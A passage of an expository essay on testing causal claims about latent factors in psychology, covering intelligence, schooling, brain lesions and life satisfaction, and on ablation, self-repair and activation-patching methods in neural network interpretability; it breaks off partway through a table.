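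These differences are small, and the proof concerns what unlimited data would show. The researcher would need nearly 30,000 treated people for 0.2248 to lie two standard errors from 0.22, even if all the other numbers were known exactly. With the share who have both symptoms, the researcher would need only about 1,600.

The researcher also has to assume a causal structure and modularity, neither of which the data establish. If fear itself provoked loathing, for example, the equations would be wrong. Modularity here means that the treatment changed how many people are depressed but not the four symptom rates. Suppose that model B is true and the treatment lowers the share of depressed people from 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose it also lowers the rate of loathing among the depressed from 0.628 to 0.54 and, as a side effect, raises it among the others from 0.052 to about 0.083. The second survey will then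 find 0.32, 0.22 and 0.128, exactly as before. A researcher who assumes modularity will wrongly conclude that model A is true, and will be unable to detect the error from the six observed numbers.

Romeijn and Williamson acknowledge that their method needs causal assumptions and new data, but argue that these are a better basis for choosing between models than a theoretical preference such as simplicity. The data can sometimes reveal a bad assumption, because some sets of six frequencies fit no version of the model. The treatment may change other things besides depression, as long as none of them causes fear or loathing, so an accident or a change in the law might serve as well as an experiment. However, they prove their result only for a latent variable with two values. They expect something similar to help with the rotation of continuous factors, the problem that divided Gould and Carroll,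 but leave that to future work.

### Effects in proportion to loadings

There is a simpler test for a single continuous factor, which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) describe in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*. They start from the usual equation, xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ, and point out that a good fit to the correlations doesn't show that f has any effects. The answers to a questionnaire could fit the equation perfectly even if each answer reflected something with its own separate effects on health. They call the model structural if, in addition, nothing affects the items except through the factor and the items themselves have no effects on anything else.

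The structural model has a consequence that anyone can check without observing f. If a treatment raises the average of f by some amount Δ, and can reach the items only through f, it must raise the average of item i by λᵢΔ. So for any two items

(change in item i) / λᵢ = (change in item j) / λⱼ

because both sides are equal to Δ. If one item has a loading of 0.8 and another a loading of 0.4, a treatment that raises the first by 0.2 must raise the second by 0.1. If it raises the first and leaves the second where it was, the structural model is false, however well a single factor describes the correlations. This is the same reasoning that separated models A and B, with loadings in place of the differences that depression makes.

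The theorem holds for any variable, not just a treatment, that is connected to the items only through the factor. The variable can be something that happens to people years later, even if a third thing, such as wealth, affects both the factor and that later outcome.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used it on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, five statements that people rate from 1 to 7. The scale does very well by the ordinary statistical standards, and the paper that introduced it has more than 34,000 citations. In an earlier analysis of a large American survey of older people, those who scored in the top third were about a quarter less likely to die over the next four years than those in the bottom third. Four of the items individually showed similar associations, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85, but the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", showed almost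 none (0.98).

Under the structural model, an item with a low loading should have a weak association, so that contrast alone doesn't refute the model. The formal test compares the average answers of people who later died with those of people who survived, and checks whether the differences are proportional to the items' loadings. With 12,135 people, the test statistic was 57.25 on 4 degrees of freedom, one for each item that can be compared with the first. If the structural model were true, the statistic would average 4, and a value at least as large as the one observed would occur about once in ninety billion samples.

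The estimates of the loadings could be wrong if the errors of different items are correlated. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore ran a second test that does not use the loadings. They divided 10,362 people into four groups by whether they died and whether they had been exercising at least once a week, then checked whether the differences between the groups followed the same pattern for every item, apart from scale. The pattern was not the same for every item (test statistic 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom).

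So no single quantity called life satisfaction underlies the five answers and accounts for all of their connection with exercise and survival. The result doesn't show what is there instead, which could be two or more factors, or separate things that each matter for health. It also doesn't show how far the differences are from proportional, because with so many people a moderate departure will produce a large statistic. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the scale a useful summary of how satisfied people are. The theorem is easiest to understand for a randomised treatment, but these tests used death and exercise, which nobody assigned.

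A factor that passes the test may still not be a single cause. In the simplest version of Thomson's model, a test that uses a fraction pᵢ of the N abilities has a loading of √pᵢ. Suppose each ability has a standard deviation of 1 and a treatment raises every ability by a small amount c. The total for test i rises by pᵢNc. Its standard deviation is √(pᵢN), so the standardised score rises by c√N × √pᵢ, in proportion to the test's loading. Better nutrition might work like this. The scores would then change as if the treatment had acted through g, even though the model contains no g. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore treat a pass as evidence that accumulates over many treatments and outcomes but never becomes a proof.

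They also point out that a treatment can change a factor that is only a summary of the items, a side effect psychologists rarely consider. For example, if four items each load 0.7 on one factor, every pair correlates at 0.49. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the people then receive a treatment that raises the first two items by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the others. Across the whole group, the correlation between the first two items rises to 0.59, and the correlation between the last two stays at 0.49. The correlation between an item from the first pair and one from the second falls to 0.44. An analyst may then find two factors instead of one. This can't happen to a structural factor, because every effect on the items must go through it.

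### What schooling changes

One obvious way to look for effects in proportion to loadings is to measure how schooling changes scores on intelligence tests. Spearman guessed in 1927 that education strongly affects the specific abilities behind each test but normally has little if any effect on g.

Schooling raises IQ scores. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) reviews the evidence, the best of which comes from changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with different areas making the change at different, nearly random times. Economists could therefore compare young men who had to stay in school with others who could leave, using the intelligence test they all took for military service at about 19. In a sample of over 100,000, an extra year of school raised IQ by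 3.7 points on average. But an IQ score is a total over many tests, so it will rise even if schooling improves only a few of them.

Ritchie and colleagues tested whether education affects g or only specific abilities. They reasoned that an effect on g should raise every ability in proportion to its loading. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at school in Scotland at age 11. At about 70, the participants took ten tests of memory, reasoning, speed and other abilities, and reported their years of full-time education. Ritchie and colleagues then compared three models, each of which adjusted for the score at age 11. In the first, education affected the ten tests only through g. In the second, it affected g and could also affect some tests directly. In the third, it affected tests directly but had no effect on g.

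The third model fit best. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the three models scored 53,515, 53,506 and 53,496. In the third model, education had direct links with seven of the ten tests, the strongest with memory for stories, and none with the other three, which tested short-term and working memory.

Those gaps are large enough to prefer the third model, but all three fit well and almost equally on the usual measures of overall fit. The data are also observational, and a single test at 11 can't capture everything that made some people stay in school longer. The later tests came nearly sixty years after school, so an early effect on g could have faded. Ritchie and colleagues also note that g isn't quite the same variable in the three models. When education has direct links with seven tests, it accounts for part of what those tests have in common,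 and g accounts only for the rest. A researcher therefore has to choose a definition of g before testing whether schooling changes it, but the right choice depends partly on the result.

If the third model is right, the strict claim that nothing affects test scores except through g is false, but few psychologists have held that claim, and Spearman did not. It is still quite possible that g exists and that schooling does not change it.

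### What brain damage changes

Brain damage acts on the system that produces the test scores. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) argue that lesions can help explain why scores on all mental tests correlate. Statistical fit can't do this, they argue, but lesions can help because the rival theories make different predictions about what happens to the other abilities when one is damaged. They conclude that damage to a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, produces a local deficit rather than a general one.

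According to Protzko and Colom, this counts against several theories, including mutualism. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, describes mutualism as the theory that separate abilities influence one another as a child develops, and so become correlated without any common cause. The argument against it is that if the abilities depend on each other, damage to one should lower the others. That seems fair if the abilities go on supporting each other, but it is less clear for mutualism as a theory of development, because a stroke at 60 comes long after the period in which one ability helped another to grow.

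Two kinds of theory survive best. One is the bifactor model, in which each test depends on g and on a separate, narrower ability that a small lesion could destroy by itself. The other is a version of Thomson's model. Jensen had argued that Thomson's shared elements were incompatible with such selective losses, but this is only partly right. Suppose two tests each use half of all the small abilities, selected independently. The tests then correlate at 0.5 and share half of the abilities each one uses. A lesion that destroyed only the abilities the first test doesn't share with the second would badly impair performance on the first and leave the second unaffected. But a lesion that destroyed everything the first test uses would also remove half of what the second needs. Thomson's model can therefore explain how a lesion partly impairs one skill and spares a correlated one, but it would have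 real trouble explaining the total loss of one skill with no effect on the other.

Lesion evidence has therefore ruled out some explanations, which the correlations could not do, but Spearman's general ability and Thomson's many small abilities both remain possible.

Other researchers have looked for g itself in the brain. Lesion mapping divides the brain into tiny cubes and, for each cube, compares the scores of patients who have damage there with the scores of those who don't. Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012), in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, studied 182 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War. Lower g was associated with damage to a network of frontal and parietal areas, mainly on the left, and to the white matter that connects them. Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate lesion-behavior mapping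 of general cognitive ability and its psychometric constituents*, studied 402 patients and found that the most critical area was deep in the left side of the brain, where several bundles of fibres converge. They then used their map to predict g in 101 new stroke patients from the location of the damage, and the predictions correlated with the patients' scores at 0.42.

*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest of these studies, examined 473 patients and again found g mainly on the left side of the brain. It tested how separating out g affects the maps of other abilities, and two of its patients show why that might matter. Both had low scores for visuospatial ability, the skill of judging shapes and positions, in a model where that score included g. One had damage on the right and average g, while the other had damage on the left and low g. Once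 the researchers separated out g, the second patient's visuospatial ability looked intact.

These maps are good evidence of where damage does the most harm, but weaker evidence that g is one thing, because the researchers first compute g by factor analysis and then look for where damage lowers it. If Thomson was right and a g score adds up many small abilities, there would still be places where damage lowers the total most, very likely including sites where many fibres converge. Finding such places therefore doesn't show that the abilities share a single cause. Bowren and colleagues also found that g and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, were statistically the same factor in their patients, though g was distinct from the other abilities they measured. The map could therefore show where damage impairs working memory rather than a more general ability.

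Not all the maps agree. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* studied the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge, which psychologists regard as close to g. It tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and found impairment only after frontal damage, with greater impairment when the damage was on the right. That study used a single test made of abstract patterns, whereas the g scores come from whole batteries of tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But if g were a single ability that both methods measure well, the maps ought to look more alike. Sozer and colleagues suggest that g may appear on the left because almost every test requires some language. Their own battery contained about as many visual tests as verbal ones, which is evidence against this explanation, but they leave the question open.

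### Fat-handed interventions

All of this evidence has the same weakness, because nobody knows exactly what the intervention changed. An intervention is fat-handed if it changes other relevant variables along with its target, as a thick finger presses two keys at once. Sozer and colleagues give the example of the brain's language network, which lies right beside a network used in many different tasks, so even a fairly small lesion can damage both. If a patient then does worse on every test that involves words, the lesion may have reduced a general ability, language ability, or both.

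Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that nearly all psychological interventions are likely to change more than their target. Therapy for depression may also give a lonely person company, improve their sleep and teach them what a therapist hopes to hear. Romeijn and Williamson could accept side effects that had no influence on the symptoms, but these clearly do influence them. Eronen adds that psychological interventions are usually *soft*, meaning that they change a variable while its ordinary causes continue to affect it. A patient in therapy can still become more depressed after losing a job. Softness alone would be a limited problem, since the argument about fear and loathing works without knowing how much the treatment changed depression. The combination is worse, because the researcher then knows neither how much the target changed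 nor what else changed with it.

Measuring a latent factor before and after a treatment usually can't settle whether the treatment changed it, because the only measure is the same set of items whose interpretation is in dispute. If the treatment directly raised scores on two of the items, the total score would rise and the treatment would seem to have worked on the factor. A researcher can test whether the items change proportionally, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend, but a disproportionate change could mean either that there is no such factor or that there is one and the treatment also affected something else.

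*The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) describes a case in which researchers worked for years without establishing whether their intervention changed what it was meant to change. According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used it should do worse on the next task that requires it. Hundreds of published studies seemed to support this. To deplete the resource, many experimenters had people cross out letters in a text according to complicated rules. When Wimmer and colleagues examined that task systematically in 2019, they found no evidence that it affected self-control. A replication across many laboratories had by then found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, close to zero. Because researchers had neither defined self-control clearly nor validated the procedures for changing it, as Eronen and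 Bringmann point out, nobody can say whether the theory is wrong or the experiments never tested it.

An intervention may also lack a single target because one psychological concept can cover several different things. Eronen's later paper discusses "impaired concentration", a symptom that psychiatrists ask about when they diagnose depression. Some patients use the phrase to mean that their mind goes blank, others that they have intrusive thoughts, and others that they drift off the subject. These probably have different causes and effects. A drug that stops intrusive thoughts would improve the average score for impaired concentration, and researchers would report that impaired concentration responds to the drug, even though it does nothing for patients whose minds go blank. Eronen argues that something is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute is among the causes of the measurement,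 but for most psychological concepts no one has shown that even this modest requirement is met.

### Differences between people and causes within a person

Even if a treatment changed only the factor it targeted, comparing groups would not establish its effect on each person. Psychologists usually assign people at random to two groups, treat one and compare the averages. Eronen observes that this is realistically the only way to hold other causes steady in psychology, and that findings about groups do not carry over to the individuals in them.

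The proportionality test compares average effects, so a treatment can pass it without raising a common factor in anyone. Suppose two items have equal loadings, and a treatment raises the first by two points in half of the people and the second by two points in the other half. Each item's average rises by one point, which is exactly the proportion the structural model requires. But the treatment raised only one item in each person, so it would be wrong to conclude that it raised a common factor. In a neural network, researchers could catch this mistake by rerunning each input with the intervention.

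The psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues made a related point in *The theoretical status of latent variables* (2003), that a factor describing differences between people need not operate inside any of them. Suppose people take an arithmetic test and a memory test every day for a hundred days. Each person has a permanent level, the same for both tests, and the two scores vary around it independently from day to day. If the permanent levels account for 80% of the variance in each test's scores across people, the two tests will correlate at 0.8 on any given day, and an analyst will find a strong general factor. But one person's scores over the hundred days will show no common factor, because a good day for arithmetic is no more likely than any other to be a good day for memory.

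The permanent level may still have effects in that person, because a constant can be a cause. The length of someone's legs affects how fast they run, although it's the same every morning. On Woodward's account, the level is a cause if changing it in that person would change the scores. Differences between people don't establish this, because they would look the same if one person's level consisted of good eyesight and a quiet home, and another's of a large vocabulary and a lot of practice at tests. Rohrer and Murayama note that psychologists are often interested in these processes within a person, but tend to avoid calling them causal even when their explanations make no sense otherwise. The claim that a pupil solved a problem because of high g is about that pupil, and none of the studies of schooling or brain damage compared a pupil with the same pupil at a different level of g.

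## Removing a component to see what depends on it

To see how a language model's output depends on its sentiment direction, a researcher runs the model on the same review twice, once normally and once with the direction ablated (removed), and compares the two outputs.

The researcher first chooses a component to remove, such as a neuron, a direction or an attention head (a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones). They then choose a value to replace its output, because the later layers must still receive some number. They also choose which inputs to test, since a component that the model relies on for film reviews may have no effect on recipes. Finally, they choose how to measure the damage. Common measures are accuracy, the probability of the correct word, and the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores that the model gives two candidate words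 before it turns scores into probabilities.

### Choosing a replacement

The simplest way to remove a component is to replace its value with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input picked at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add the option of using whichever constant reduces the model's performance least on the chosen inputs.

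The choice can change the conclusion. Suppose a component has the value 5.5 after a favourable review and 4.5 after an unfavourable one. Other components contribute +2 after a favourable review and −2 after an unfavourable one, and the last layer has learned to expect a value of about 5 from this component:

preference for "great" over "terrible" = other components + value − 5

| Replacement | After a favourable review | After an unfavourable review | Average probability of the right word |
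|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 | −2.5 | 92% |
| Zero | −3 | −7 | 52% |
| Average (5) | +2 | −2 | 88% |
| Value from a random review | +2.5 or +1.5 | −2.5 or −1.5 | 87% |

Replacing the component's output with zero makes the model give "terrible" the higher probability after every review, so the component looks indispensable. If we replace the output with its average instead, the model still gets every review right, and the component seems to add a little to a result that other parts mostly produce. The second conclusion is better, because most of the damage from zero comes from removing the constant 5, which the last layer depends on but which contains no information about the review.

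Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used averages for this reason, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) runs its main experiments with zeros and then with averages. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that averages did more damage than zeros in their image classifiers. That may be because a unit that is inactive on most images and strongly active on a few almost never takes its average value.

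Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information about the input, or it can "spoof" the later layers by supplying false information, so that they treat the input as a different one or reach a state that never occurred in training. Zero, the average and a random input's value all delete the same information, so if one of them does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as the average, 17.7% as much as a random input's value and 11.1% as much as zero. The best constant does the least damage by definition, but the gap could have been much smaller. On this task, most of the damage that would be counted as a component's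 importance under the usual methods came from spoofing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacements on one scale. They take two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, on which the component has the values a and a′. If m is the midpoint between these values, replacing a with v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and a dose of −1 swaps in the opposite value. For the favourable review above, a = 5.5, a′ = 4.5 and m = 5. Setting the component to its average, m, is then a dose of 0, as a researcher would want. But setting it to zero is a dose of −10, which shifts it ten times as far below the average, towards the opposite sentiment, as swapping in a′ does.

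### What a drop in performance shows

If removing a component lowers performance, and a mild replacement does too, the network's output depended on that component for the inputs tested. A dispute about image classifiers shows that calling a component important makes little sense without specifying the inputs and the measure.

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether a unit that responds to only one category matters more than one that responds to many. They defined selectivity as

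(average activity for the favourite category − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

which is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to a single category. They then ablated units one at a time. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the damage (correlation 0.095). In one that classifies small photographs, the more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428). Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need its highly selective units to perform well.

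Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what such units do. In a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, they removed one unit that responds to beds. Accuracy dropped by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms, but overall accuracy only went from 50.6% to 50.4%, because a unit that matters for a few of the 365 categories can't change the average much. Selectivity did predict the largest drop that a unit caused in any one category. The largest of 365 drops will be above zero partly by chance, but chance wouldn't explain why the categories that lost the most accuracy also matched what the unit responded to.

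A good removal test includes inputs on which the component should not matter. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) counts an attention head as responsible for a retrieval task only if removing it harms that task more than it harms performance under three matched control conditions. If a head passes this test, general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the drop in performance.

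A specific drop still doesn't reveal what the component does. Hu and colleagues used a songbird experiment to distinguish a component's relevance from its role. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected a silencing drug into a brain region called Nif in five zebra finches. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were as variable and unstructured as those of young birds that have just begun to learn. In another experiment, they permanently destroyed Nif in five birds. When these birds resumed singing two days later, their songs were much the same as before, although they had not practised in between.

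The explanation lay in HVC, a region that receives signals from Nif and controls the timing of the song. In birds that lost Nif on one side, HVC's activity during singing changed sharply at first, then returned to its old pattern over the next few days. HVC could evidently produce the song without information from Nif, but not immediately after losing that input. Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role *permissive*, as opposed to *instructive*, where a region supplies information that the behaviour needs. They found a similar pattern in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex ruined the timing, but one of these rats performed as well as ever ten days after the researchers destroyed the same area.

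The constant 5 in the example above is permissive in this sense. Ablation in a trained network resembles the sudden silencing, because the weights are fixed and the later layers cannot readjust as HVC did. A large drop in performance may mean only that the later layers received an input they couldn't handle. A researcher could briefly retrain the rest of the network after removing the component, but it might then learn a new way to do the task. Using the best constant partly solves the problem, because that value disrupts the later layers least.

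Recovery doesn't prove that a role was permissive, either. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in birds' HVC, the region that produces the song. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days but eventually became very similar to the originals. So a brain can apparently also recover from damage to a part that was doing essential work.

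### When removing a component changes nothing

If removing a component leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use that component. It may also be that the component was inactive on the chosen inputs, that its effects along two paths cancelled out, or that another part of the model compensated for its removal.

The best-known case of the last kind comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They traced this behaviour to a circuit, a set of 26 attention heads that together produce it. Three of these, the name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Ablating all three reduced the logit difference between the two names by only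 5%, because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated. Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, but one had been copying the wrong name.

Backups make it hard to know whether a circuit is complete. Suppose a network contains two circuits, either of which can produce a behaviour alone. A researcher who finds only the first can reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and will notice the mistake only after removing that circuit from the full network and seeing that the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were close when they chose the heads at random or by type, but when they searched for the heads whose removal produced the largest gap, it reached 87% of the original logit difference.

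They guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found one layer compensating for another in models trained without dropout, so dropout is at least not required.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, with the drop in that score when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

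Some of this repair happens without any backup, because language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair of direct effects to this rescaling.

Two papers from 2026 examine backups more closely. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Neuroscientists have seen a similar pattern in the control of eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, an animal that loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus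 has only temporary trouble moving its eyes, but losing both causes lasting trouble.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if the researcher measures each component separately in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For example, if two heads each have an effect of 0.01 in the intact model, and removing the name movers raises the first head's effect to 0.6 but leaves the second's at 0.01, only the first is a backup. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is no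 better than chance. The method works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that most backups are dormant. They propose that a later component often opposes the main one all along, as a counterweight, so that removing the main component also removes what the counterweight was pushing against. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, but a series of doses can. A backup that switches on should do nothing new until the main signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight's contribution E to the right answer should change steadily with the dose:

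E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the main component, and γ is negative for a counterweight. In four language models judging statements true or false, 68 of 81 later directions had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

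On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues' explanation therefore accounts well for much of self-repair, but not for the other three heads, and it holds only for doses between 1 and −1. Some models may combine the two mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M. The backup heads' response grew with each removal, while suppression by another group of heads fell almost to zero.

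Whichever mechanism is at work, ablating one component will understate how much the model relies on what that component carries. One remedy is to remove more at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single unit barely changed a language model's predictions, because many units carried the same feature, and recommends ablating the feature's direction across all of them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which selective units looked unhelpful when researchers removed them one at a time but beneficial when they removed many. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found that suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition in a model of human vision, language and hearing. Steering can also get around redundancy, because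 steering a component may change the output even when the model can do without that component.

### Checking a dictionary by ablation

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder geometrically, by the cosine of the angle between a known direction and the closest one in the dictionary. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether dictionary entries that match in this way also have the expected effect.

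Bal began with a toy network whose 22 well-represented features were known in advance, and trained one good autoencoder and one deliberately poor one. For each feature, Bal found the closest dictionary entry, presented inputs that contained only that feature, set the entry to zero and calculated

ablation specificity = fall in the target feature's output / average change in the other outputs

If the target falls by 0.6 and the others change by 0.02 on average, the specificity is 30. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the target about as much as it affected the others. Bal then ran a similar test on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts.

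| Autoencoder | Features with a geometric match | Matches that were ever active | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, toy network | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | 133.8 |
| Poor, toy network | 18 of 22 | 15 of 18 | 68.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1.63 |

The toy network's features counted as matched at a cosine of 0.90 or more, and its medians also include a few matched features outside the 22. An entry that was never active stayed at zero whenever its feature was present, so ablating it could not have any effect.

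All five inactive matches in the toy network had the same cause, which better training doesn't prevent. The network had placed two features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned a single entry for both. An entry can't take negative values, so it responded to only one of the features. The cosine for the other feature was still as high as 0.9998 because it was calculated without regard to sign.

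The paper's abstract reports a much higher failure rate, "up to 77%" of the features that pass the geometric test. That figure comes from an earlier run of the poor autoencoder, in which 17 of the 22 closest entries were never active. Only one of those 17 had a cosine of at least 0.90, so the later run's 3 in 18 is a fairer estimate of how often a geometric match had no effect.

Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 small. Bal estimated a direction for each concept from eight prompts that expressed it and eight that didn't, and lowered the required cosine to 0.50. Few concepts had a match even then, which could be due to the estimated directions rather than the dictionary. Six of the seven matches were active, but that is a weak requirement. The median specificity was 1.63, meaning that ablating the typical entry affected its own concept only slightly more than the others, and with seven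 features the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 5.34. One entry was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so geometry alone gave Bal little basis for naming it after any one of them.

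## Replacing a component's value with one from another input

Ablating a component can show that the output depends on it, but not what information it carries. Activation patching comes closer to showing what it carries, because the researcher can check whether inserting the component's value from another input changes the output as the difference between the inputs would predict.

*PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, uses two prompts about landmarks and runs the model three times.

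1. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations.
2. The researcher runs it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. The researcher runs the target prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one word with the activation from the source run.

If the third run ends in "Paris", replacing the activation was enough, in this context, to produce the other answer. If it still ends in "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts probably reached the output by another route. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

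The method's names include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Its results can depend on how the researcher alters the prompt, so *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping words rather than adding random noise.

Suppose that ablating a component makes "Rome" less likely. The component might identify the city, or it might only supply a constant that later layers need. Suppose also that patching in its values from prompts about the Eiffel Tower, the Brandenburg Gate and the Kremlin produces "Paris", "Berlin" and "Moscow". Patching a constant would change nothing, since it is the same on every prompt, so the component must carry information that varies with the landmark. That information could be the city or the landmark itself, because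 both would give the same three answers. To distinguish these hypotheses, the researcher needs swaps for which they predict different outputs.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one, turns this into a general procedure. A researcher proposes an algorithm that might describe what the network does, maps each of its variables to a part of the network, and makes the same swaps in both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a task in which the input is four shapes. The right answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

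Y₁ = whether the first two shapes match

Y₂ = whether the last two shapes match

answer = whether Y₁ and Y₂ are the same

Suppose the target input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. A researcher who thinks that a certain group of neurons carries Y₁ can replace their values with those from another input. A rival hypothesis is that these neurons carry the identity of the first shape, which later layers then compare with the second. The two hypotheses predict different answers for some sources:

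| First pair in the source input | Prediction if the neurons carry Y₁ | Prediction if they carry the first shape |
|---|---|---|
| Square, pentagon | True | True |
| Square, square | False | True |
| Pentagon, triangle | True | False |

Ablating the neurons would harm performance under either hypothesis. Swapping in their values from another input tests what information they carry, because each hypothesis predicts a particular answer for each source input.

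The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out the algorithm above. It scored 100%, including on all 531,441 ways of putting Y₁ from one input and Y₂ from another into a third.

A lower score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the three shapes are equally common, two random inputs agree on Y₁ five times in nine, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. So a group of neurons that had no effect would score 56% in a network that solves the task. The same neurons would score zero if the researcher used only swaps that should change the answer.

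In a trained network, the algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. Researchers therefore often use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations. Training leaves the network's weights frozen and adjusts the rotation until swapping some of the new coordinates gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues used this method to match the same algorithm to a network that had learned the shapes task, even though they couldn't tell from its weights how it worked. But the search chooses directions because patching them has the right effect, and a direction can have that effect without carrying the variable when the network runs normally.

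### A direction that only seems to carry the concept

To patch along a single direction, the researcher changes only the part of the activation that lies along it. If v is the direction, with length 1, then

patched activation = target + (source · v − target · v) v

where source · v is how far the source activation extends along v. Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from the target.

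Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, (u, d). The first, u, is +1 after a favourable film review and −1 after an unfavourable one, but no later part of the model reads it. The second, d, is 0 after every review, though the later layers would respond if it changed. The model gets its verdict from elsewhere, as a signal s that is +1 or −1:

preference for "great" over "terrible" = s + 2d

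Now suppose we patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 from an unfavourable review, (−1, 0), into a favourable one, (1, 0). The activations have components −1/√2 and 1/√2 along v, respectively. The difference, −√2, times v is (−1, −1). Adding that to (1, 0) gives (0, −1), so d is now −1 and the preference falls from +1 to −1, the value it would have for an unfavourable review.

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Preference for "great" |
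|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | +1 |
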